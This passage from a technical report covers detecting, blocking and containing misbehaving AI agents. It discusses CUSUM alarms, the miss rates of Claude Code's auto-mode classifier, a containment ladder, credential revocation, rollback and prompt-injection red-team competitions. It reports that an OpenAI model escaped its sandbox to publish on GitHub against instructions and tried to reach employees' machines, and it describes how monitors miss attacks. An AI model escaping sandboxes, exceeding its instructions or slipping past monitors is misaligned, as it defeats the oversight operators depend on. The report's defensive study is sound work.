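Here x_t is the surprise of the latest transition in bits, and k is an allowance for ordinary surprise. The detector raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. With k = 2 and a threshold of 5, the salary leak from the transition model scores as follows:

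| Transition | Surprise | Surprise − 2 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` → `read_file` | 0.74 | −1.26 | 0 |
| `read_file` → `send_email` | 5.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| `send_email` → `send_email` | 6.64 | 4.64 | 8.28 |

The alarm comes at the third transition, when the assistant proposes its second email. By then, the first email has already been sent. The detector can stop the second from reaching another stranger only if it runs before the program executes the call.

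CUSUM also keeps a long session from hiding a short attack. After 98 ordinary transitions, its total is still at or near zero, so the two suspicious ones raise it as much as they would at the start of the session.

Lowering the threshold to 3 would also catch the first email, where S_t is 3.64. But in 10 cases out of 500, the assistant legitimately sent an email straight after opening a file, and each of those emails would have set off the alarm.

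*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, gives two guarantees for the method. Both apply if x_t − k is the logarithm of a ratio like Wald's. With a threshold of h bits, harmless work continues for at least 2ʰ calls on average before a false alarm. When the threshold is high, CUSUM's worst-case detection delay is also close to the shortest possible for any method that meets the same limit on false alarms.

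The accounts office can meet the condition by setting k to log₂ 6, about 2.6, so that x_t − k compares the normal assistant with one that picks at random from the six events that can follow a call. A threshold of 5 then guarantees an average of only 32 transitions before a false alarm, although the real average may be much higher. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 requires a threshold of 13.3, which would delay the alarm for the salary leak from the second email to the fourth.

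Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM on agents that failed through looping, tool errors, drifting goals or corrupted content. The program sets the threshold using only healthy runs. It records the highest CUSUM total in each run and picks a value that only 5% of those totals exceed. Collecting the data and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond in total and doesn't require calling a language model.

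CUSUM is less useful when a run ends soon after a failure starts. Dubey compared it with a simpler detector that judges each step separately. CUSUM's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps followed the start of the failure, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. On a collection of failures from another project, 61% of which ended within three steps, CUSUM detected only 4.8% with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, which is about as good as flagging runs at random. The accounts-payable assistant normally handles a bill in five calls, which gives CUSUM very little to accumulate.

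The threshold also has to be set using the agent that the detector will monitor. When Dubey set it using one model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, the detector flagged 75% of healthy runs. These results come from a single-author preprint and concern failures rather than attacks.

A fixed check, which recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, did better than the statistical monitor on some of the same runs. It caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. But zero false alarms in 63 runs is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 4.6%, so the result doesn't show that the check solves the base-rate problem. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false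 alarms.

### Checks that block a call

Claude Code's auto mode checks tool calls before they run. It allows some without using its classifier, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, where version control records the changes. The other calls first go to a fast filter, which gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. The classifier reasons about a call at length only if the filter flags it. Most calls are therefore delayed only briefly, and the longer check rarely runs.

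Anthropic measured both stages on its own product, using real calls by its employees, real cases of overeager behaviour and artificial attempts to steal data:

| Version | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of false alarms, but it also lets through more dangerous actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

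The 0.4% false-block rate is per call. If the errors are independent, a harmless session of 100 checked calls has a 33% chance of at least one false block. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 17% of blocks are correct. Anthropic can accept this because a blocked call doesn't end the session. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, so C is the extra work of one retry.

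After auto mode blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three calls. In practice such runs are much more common, because an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar, and the classifier is likely to make the same mistake again.

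Independent results are far less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of them were file edits that auto mode's classifier never evaluates. Counting those edits, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

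Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary traffic. The difference shows how much an error rate depends on the work. A company whose staff give vague instructions might get an error rate closer to the one Ji and colleagues found.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to its paid testers. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that worked with Anthropic, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier missed 12% of these cases before changes and 7% afterwards. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions,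 but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

### Reviews after the call

Reviewing calls after they run doesn't delay the agent, and the review can use a slower model that reads the whole trace, but it can't prevent the call that caused the alarm. An agent that makes one call every five seconds makes 360 in half an hour, and the accounts-payable assistant could pay many bills in that time. Later review suits calls the company can undo, or harm that builds up slowly, but a payment needs a check beforehand.

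Few precision figures have been published. Snowflake's review confirmed 21 of 610 flagged sessions as dangerous, a precision of 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved cases were also dangerous. With the costs assumed for the accounts office, alarms with that precision would justify pausing a session but not ending one. Snowflake, which is building the detector into a product it sells, warns that these figures don't represent accuracy in production. The reviewers examined only flagged sessions, so the figures also don't measure how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

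In a later trial of its two-stage detector, Snowflake analysed about 12,000 sessions by its engineering staff and flagged three people. One alarm was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled network scanning. One correct alarm in three is much better than 3.4%, but three alarms are too few to establish a rate, and the trial counted people instead of sessions.

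The detector now processes about 18,000 internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which is fewer than 36. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take up to nine hours a day. Accounting for what each employee is authorised to do reduces this work. In a trial with security testers, the detector at first flagged every participant for risky activity, but it raised no alerts once their authorised testing was taken into account.

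OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' work after the fact, monitoring almost all of it and sending the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. In August 2026 it added a stricter rule for training and evaluation runs in which its most capable models use tools. An alarm in one of these runs pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

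Under this rule, an unresolved alarm counts as correct. That makes sense if H is much larger than C. Pausing a training run wastes expensive computing time, but OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems a month earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes. If the two periods run one after the other, an agent could continue for an hour after its first harmful action.

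The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. According to The Next Web, OpenAI will not charge customers for it. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the safeguards released with GPT-6 Astra will also flag ordinary work, so harmless tasks may slow down, pause or stop.

Whether an alarm can stop a session also depends on how a company connects its agent to the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* distinguishes three cases. If the agent uses certain features that preserve a conversation between requests, the monitor can link the next request to the same conversation and block it. Without those features, the monitor can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically, so the company's own software has to receive the alert and stop the session. Agents that use OpenAI's Chat Completions interface get neither alerts nor automatic blocking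 from this system.

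## What does automatic containment do to a running session?

Once an alarm is strong enough to act on, the operator has to decide whether to stop one payment, the assistant's access to the bank, or every session that runs on the same model. A stronger response prevents more harm, but it also interrupts more legitimate work and can destroy evidence of what happened.

### Eight responses, from mildest to most severe

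*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, proposes a "graduated containment ladder" that runs from slowing tool calls, through pausing and isolating the agent, to a kill switch with no way back. A fuller scale for the accounts-payable assistant has eight steps:

| Response | What it preserves | What it destroys or delays | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | The rest of the session | That call | Approve the call and run it |
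| Slow the session | The whole session | Time, including for honest work | Lift the rate limit |
| Make it read-only | The context and the ability to look things up | Payments, emails and saved notes | Restore the permissions |
| Pause for review | The context and the unfinished plan | Time, and any deadline that passes | Resume from the same point |
| Revoke credentials | The context and the logs | Access to every service that checks them | Issue new credentials |
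| Cut the network | Files and memory in the sandbox | All remote work, including exchanges in progress | Reconnect, then check what got through |
| End the session | Whatever the program saved elsewhere | The context and unsaved work | Start again in a new session |
| Stop every session of the agent or model | Saved logs and files | The whole service, for all its users | Restart in stages |

Slowing a session gives reviewers time to catch up. Limiting the assistant to one call a minute instead of one every five seconds would allow it 30 calls in half an hour. Slowing the session doesn't help if the first of those calls makes a $100,000 payment.

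A read-only session can still do useful work, such as listing the bills that are due. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of response "narrowing", in which the program removes some permissions while the session runs and every later check uses the reduced set. Every component that checks permissions has to apply the reduction. If the gateway blocks `pay_invoice` but the session's bank token still allows payments, code in the sandbox may be able to make payments without calling the tool.

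If all the company's agents share a token, revoking it cuts them all off. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends credentials unique to each run, so that an operator can cut off one session and leave the others working.

Stopping every session makes sense when the same attack text is reaching many of them, because ending sessions one alarm at a time would be too slow. The company then has to pay its bills some other way. AWS advises keeping fallback systems and staff for essential work, and warns that people may lose the skills for jobs that agents have taken over.

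### One containment, step by step

Suppose the assistant opens a hostile attachment, reads a supplier's contract and emails its contents to a stranger. When it proposes a second email, the detector raises an alarm. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* sets out an automatic sequence for this situation:

1. **Take a forensic snapshot.** The program copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage. Here, the snapshot would include the hostile attachment and the second email.
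2. **Revoke the credentials.** The program attaches a deny-all policy to the agent's role, which is its identity within AWS. Investigators can still examine the role, but AWS refuses any request made under it.
3. **Broadcast a quarantine event.** Workflows that depend on the assistant switch to a fallback. The weekly payment run might pass its unpaid bills to a clerk instead of failing.

The snapshot comes first because a later step could destroy the evidence. However, if the snapshot takes 20 seconds and the assistant is still running, it can make four more calls in that time. The deny-all policy covers only AWS services, so if the bank issued its own token, somebody has to revoke it at the bank.

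Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute advise acting on four layers at once, as Help Net Security reports:

| Layer | Action | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | The bank and the supplier database refuse the assistant's tokens |
| Network | Block egress | The proxy stops forwarding the sandbox's traffic |
| Tools | Disable tool access and freeze state | The gateway refuses all calls, and the context stays as it was |
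| Data | Restrict data and increase logging | The contracts folder closes, and further attempts to open it leave a record |

The overlap protects against mistakes. If everyone forgot the bank token, the network block would still stop code in the sandbox from using it. Freezing the session also solves the problem of the 20-second snapshot, because the gateway can refuse every call immediately and the program can then copy the idle session.

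AWS warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because somebody could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. It also advises testing the whole procedure every quarter.

AWS aims to isolate an agent within minutes. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds can make 24 calls in two minutes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. But that claim is about agents that try to leave their boundary, and such an attempt is easier to recognise than an email sent to the wrong person.

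### What can continue after the stop

Suppose that before the alarm, the assistant had also told the bank to make a payment at midnight. The operator successfully cancels the task, ends the process and revokes the token. The bank may still make the payment, because it accepted the order while the token was valid.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of these confirmations is enough. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that a service received the request or tried to carry it out. Ending a process doesn't affect jobs it has already handed to other computers. Revoking a token may not affect tokens derived from it, or work that another service has already accepted.

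In the proposed solution, the operator first retires the session's authority so that nobody can issue new permissions based on it. Each outside service then puts up a "fence", a rule at the point where an action takes effect, which refuses anything that still relies on the old authority. Finally, each service accounts for what it accepted before the fence went up, and a coordinator checks that no message is still in transit between services. The verdict is that the authority is finished, still active, or of unknown status. If a bank offers neither a fence nor a way to ask about pending orders, the status is unknown, and waiting longer doesn't show that the authority is finished.

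In Zhu and Wang's tests, an already scheduled action went through in three runs without a fence and was blocked in four runs with a fence. The tests used the researchers' own software and no real outside service, so they show that the mechanism works but not that any bank will provide it.

Pausing or cancelling a session may not stop all of the agent's actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of six widely used agent frameworks, the software that runs the agent loop. None of the frameworks reliably prevented further actions. Five could pause an action for approval, but in all five, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause. Some actions also finished after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

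When Khan connected real models to the unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem didn't appear in more natural customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. It blocked every failure he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

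If the assistant has delegated work to sub-agents, ending its own session may leave them running. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a design in which revoking a credential also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that the operator needs a reliable record of every sub-process the agent started. Some sub-agents may also work for someone else. If the purchasing department uses the same document-reading agent, deleting it would stop purchasing's work too. Zhu and Wang would let that work continue only under authority that doesn't come from the stopped session.

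Containing the session doesn't stop a thief who has copied the assistant's token from using it on another computer. Revoking the token at the service that issued it stops the thief only if other services check the token again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that some systems evaluate permissions once at startup and keep relying on the result.

A false note about a supplier's payment terms can outlast the session in which the assistant saved it. NHIMG, an industry group, recommends quarantining an agent's memory, searchable documents and tool definitions after a suspected injection. The operator also has to find out what the assistant did because of the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. The operator could then search for the false note and get a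 limited list of payments to check.

### What an operator can undo

An operator can always undo changes to the agent's context by deleting everything after a chosen point. But as *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains, whether anyone can reverse a change to the outside world depends on the action. Deleting the record of a payment from the context doesn't return the money, and the agent may then pay again because the record is gone.

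Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a default rule for each. The examples from the accounts office show how the classes might apply there:

| Class | Chance of recovery | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Act | Look up a supplier |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private spreadsheet with a saved earlier version |
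| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Place an order that the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Make a payment that only the bank can try to recall |
| R4 | No recovery | Never act alone | Email salaries to an outsider |

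R1 requires that a backup exists, that the agent has permission to write the old version back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version.

Restoring an old version can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then undid the program's edit in three ways. Replacing the whole file with the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge removed only the program's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a person. A more cautious method detected the later change and left the file for a person to deal with. Similarly, an operator who restores last night's supplier register after an attack could delete the suppliers that clerks added this morning.

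If nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may repair some of the damage. The idea comes from 1987 database research that paired each step of a long task with a repair. *POLAR* (2026) describes several agent systems built on this idea. One of them, SagaLLM, prepares the repairs while it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. If the assistant had paid a bill and then emailed the supplier to confirm, it would first send a correction and then request a refund. The supplier might refuse the refund, and it would still have read both emails.

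Few researchers have worked on rolling back an agent's changes. Only 27 of the 435 works coded in *Always-On Agents* include any way to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while doing what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

For R3 and R4 actions, containment therefore works best before the call. One method is to hold back the action without stopping the agent. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) describes a system that holds outside effects while the agent works and releases them only after checking the whole sequence. The salary email would wait in an outbox until a check had traced its contents to the salary file. This is harder when the next step depends on a real response, such as the bank's confirmation of a payment.

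Asking a person each time also interrupts harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless sessions and counted 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per session. Of the 770 sessions in which the agent had completed its task, about 85% would have been paused for approval at least once. Claude Code's users approved nearly all requests, so the extra ones might not stop many harmful actions. The classes are also debatable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had. The classes also don't measure severity, because a routine confirmation to a supplier is as irreversible as the salary leak.

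### OpenAI's trace monitor

In July 2026 OpenAI published the fullest account so far of a monitor that pauses sessions. The company had given staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During a test on a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

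OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this didn't undo the disclosure because other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and other incidents, including the attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, made the model's actions easier for users to inspect, and added the monitor.

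The monitor reads the whole trace as it grows and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. This is the fourth response on the scale of eight. The user examines the session and can let it continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm does little harm because the model keeps its context and can resume where it stopped.

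To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones had. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, though another company might have rated two of the missed cases as more severe. In one, the model had no good reason to act but connected to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. In the other, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

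This is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI built the monitor, chose the test cases and judged the results, and didn't publish the number of cases or a false-positive rate. The model also doesn't behave the same way every time, and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly, so some of the earlier misbehaviour may not have recurred.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. That report covers one internal deployment, and it appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting them to interrupt harmless work less often.

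### When the detector is down

If the detector crashes, the program can either let calls through unchecked (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). Claude Code's shell sandbox fails open by default. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend instead that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when in doubt. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail.

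The accounts office could combine the two by letting the assistant read and look things up while the detector is down, but holding its payments and emails. Waghmare and Sufi's system similarly treats an edit as irreversible if it can't save the file's earlier version, and it withheld the edit in all 12 tests of this situation.

### False alarms as a weapon

When a system fails closed, an attacker who can't steal the company's money could still set off alarms to stop it from paying its bills. With the costs assumed earlier, 100 deliberate false alarms would cost the company $500 if each one paused a session and $50,000 if each one ended a session. If a single suspicious invoice could stop every session, anyone who knew the mailbox's address could shut down the accounts office.

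The operator can limit this by quarantining the suspicious invoice and letting the assistant go on to the next one. Stopping every session should require stronger evidence, such as confirmed harm in several sessions. But a sender whose invoices keep setting off alarms may also be an attacker looking for one that works, so the operator shouldn't ignore repeated alarms.

### Half-finished work and release

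Stopping a session partway through a task can lead a later session to repeat an action. If the program ends the session after the bank has paid a bill but before anyone has marked it as paid, the next session may pay it again. Khan found that one framework design repeats some completed actions when a paused session resumes. A policy check that rejects invoice numbers already paid would prevent a double payment, as long as the list of paid invoices is kept after the session ends.

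Someone then has to decide whether the session may continue. OpenAI leaves this to the user, who knows the task and can often recognise a false alarm quickly. This works poorly if the user is a dishonest clerk or an employee who has unknowingly pasted in an attacker's prompt. AWS recommends that more than one person authorise the return of a quarantined agent. The accounts office could reasonably let the clerk resume a session after a brief pause, but require a second person's approval once the program has revoked credentials.

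The context in the snapshot still contains the hostile attachment, so before resuming, whoever releases the assistant needs to roll the context back to before the assistant opened the attachment, delete any notes it saved afterwards and issue new credentials. They also need to check its payments against the bank's records and add the completed ones to the shortened context.

### Legal duties and government guidance

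Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change how they behave. An assistant that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but one that pays invoices probably isn't.

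These duties don't apply yet. The original dates for high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to a Council of the EU document. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the obligations the European Commission proposed to postpone. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028.

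Government guidance on agents is more specific, but most of it is advice. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend live monitoring with a way to interrupt a task, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They want a person to approve actions that could do serious harm if they are wrong, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. For Australian government bodies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches, rollback to the last known safe state and secure decommissioning, since an agent that isn't properly retired may keep its access.

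## How do red-team campaigns test the limits and the containment?

A company that has given its agent limits and a way to stop it still needs to find out whether they work. It can ask a red team, a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission, to try to make the agent do harm. Published results often merge three different tests:

- A resistance test measures whether the model follows hostile instructions.
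- An assumed-compromise test starts with a model that complies with every attack, and measures whether the limits outside it still prevent harm.
- A containment test measures whether an alarm stops a harmful session in time.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, if the model refuses every hostile invoice, no bad payment reaches the policy check, so testers don't learn whether the check works.

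### A campaign from start to finish

A campaign against the accounts-payable assistant might go as follows:

1. The company lists the forbidden outcomes. For example, no money may reach an account outside the supplier register, no contract may reach an outside address, and no session may act after somebody has stopped it.
2. It sets the attackers' access and budget. They might get three weeks and 500 invoices, with no view of the assistant's context.
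3. It builds a copy of the system with the real rules and detector but a fake bank and mailbox.
4. It runs harmless work alongside the attacks, so that the hostile invoices arrive among 1,000 ordinary ones.
5. The red team attacks in rounds, and revises its attacks after each round.
6. A program looks for forbidden outcomes in the fake bank's ledger and the outbox.
7. The company repairs what failed, and the red team tries again with both old and new attacks.

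Scale AI, which tests agents for other companies, begins by writing a "harm taxonomy", according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. The taxonomy usually has about 15 categories, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. Scale then tests the agents with automated prompts, followed by human testers. In a recent project for a professional services firm, the human testers got agents to break their rules 68% of the time over several turns. Scale's categories can include talking about a competitor as well as giving illegal loans, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents did serious harm.

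The copy needs its own egress control. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes several evaluations in 2026 that reached real people and organisations.

A red-team campaign needs harmless tasks alongside the attacks, because otherwise an assistant that refused every invoice would pass. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with human attackers, an attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task. That rule keeps attackers from winning just by disrupting the agent's work, but it would be too strict for the accounts office, where a stolen payment matters even if the other bills go unpaid.

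### Public competitions

Gray Swan ran the first very large competition of this kind from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from Britain's AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers added scenarios each week for four weeks. An AI system judged the attacks immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts. The prizes, worth $171,800 in total, rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks.

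The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, probably because it counts user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Indirect injections had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, the category that would include a fraudulent payment, the rates were 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct ones.

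All of those models are now old. The benchmark that the organisers built from the best attacks is the one Anthropic no longer reports.

Later competitions concentrate on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. One judge checked the tool calls, and another compared the answer with written criteria.

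The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and on Gemini in all 37.

The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those attacks stayed hidden. For Opus 4.5, about 24% stayed hidden, which implies that it took a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its reported rate. The accounts office would lose the money either way, but a clerk who notices the payment can call the bank.

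In another respect, the competition was harsher than ordinary use, because attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, successes against every model accumulated at a fairly steady pace as the attempts went on, so a competition with a larger budget would probably have found more.

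The success rate for indirect injection fell from 27.1% in the 2025 competition to 3.2% in this one. Better models may explain part of the fall, but the scenarios and the unit of counting also changed, and the concealment rule was new.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that wants demanding test attacks should therefore collect them against the most resistant model it can find.

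Some attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had beaten, so a single retest after a repair is unreliable. If an attack works half the time and the company tries it once, there is a 50% chance it will fail even if the repair did nothing. If the company tries it five times, the chance that all five attempts fail is about 3%.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that governments take part in these events because real attackers keep changing their methods, so a fixed benchmark becomes outdated. CAISI helped design the analysis and receives data from the competition for its own tests.

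The competition is now held regularly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. Testing the whole product is more useful to a customer than testing the model alone, because it includes any permissions and filters the developer has added.

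### Official hijacking evaluations

CAISI has also run its own evaluations of agent hijacking, its term for indirect injection that makes an agent act for the attacker. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on AgentDojo with an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the office workspace tasks, and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Overfitting probably doesn't explain this, because the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which the testers hadn't used during development. The model is long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% is a good reason to distrust any low success rate from attacks that weren't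 adapted to the system under test.

Holding tasks back is equally useful when a company tests a fix. If engineers develop the fix while looking at 50 hostile invoices, it may work only on those 50. The red team should test it on another set that the engineers haven't seen.

CAISI also corrected faults in the AgentDojo benchmark and added new outcomes, such as running an unknown program, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

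A company should report red-team results separately for each forbidden outcome, because an average gives minor and serious harms equal weight. Across one set of five outcomes, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% after 25 attempts at each. One of the five was sending a harmless email, while another was stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and costs the company $10 when it succeeds, while another works 5% of the time and costs $50,000. The average success rate is 47.5%, but the expected loss per attempt is $9 for the first and $2,500 for the second.

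### Testing the limits with a model that always complies

In May 2026, the software company Red Hat published an assumed-compromise test, in which its engineer Roy Belio examined which protections around an agent would still work if the model offered none. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all his attack prompts, so with either model the attack success rate would have been 0% even with every protection around the agent switched off. He therefore used a model that complied with every prompt.

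Belio sent 91 prompts to an agent called OpenClaw in each of three setups. In one, the agent had full access to its tools and no controls. In another, its tools ran in a separate container without credentials, with a network limit. The last setup added a filter for prompt injections. If a tool call failed, the agent looked for alternatives by itself, so one prompt could lead to several attempts. The ranges in this table cover different probes within a category:

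| Attack category | No controls | Sandbox and network limit | With filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the server cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguised instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting false memories or settings | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

Moving the tools away from the credentials ended credential theft. The filter stopped the disguised instructions but let through some plainly worded harmful requests, because it looks for attempts to override the model's instructions. Nothing stopped the agent from saving false memories, because writing to its own workspace is part of its job.

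The 91 prompts came from 15 probes, about six per probe, so most of these percentages are very rough. The rate for false memories and settings rose when Belio added the filter, probably by chance, since a filter that only removes hostile text is unlikely to help an attacker.

Some zeros in the table are also more reliable than others. An agent can't steal a credential that isn't in its container, however the attacker words the request. The filter's zero is less reliable because the filter recognises patterns in text, Belio used a fixed set of prompts, and adaptive attacks have beaten filters of this type before.

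The trial also revealed a mistake that a design review could easily have missed. The network limit allowed one necessary kind of traffic to go to any destination, and Belio got a file out that way. The obvious fix didn't work because of how the platform translates addresses, so he had to write the rule differently. He also tried eight ways to gain more privileges inside the sandbox. All failed, but only because of an unplanned side effect of how the agent connected to the sandbox. A later software update could remove that protection without anyone noticing.

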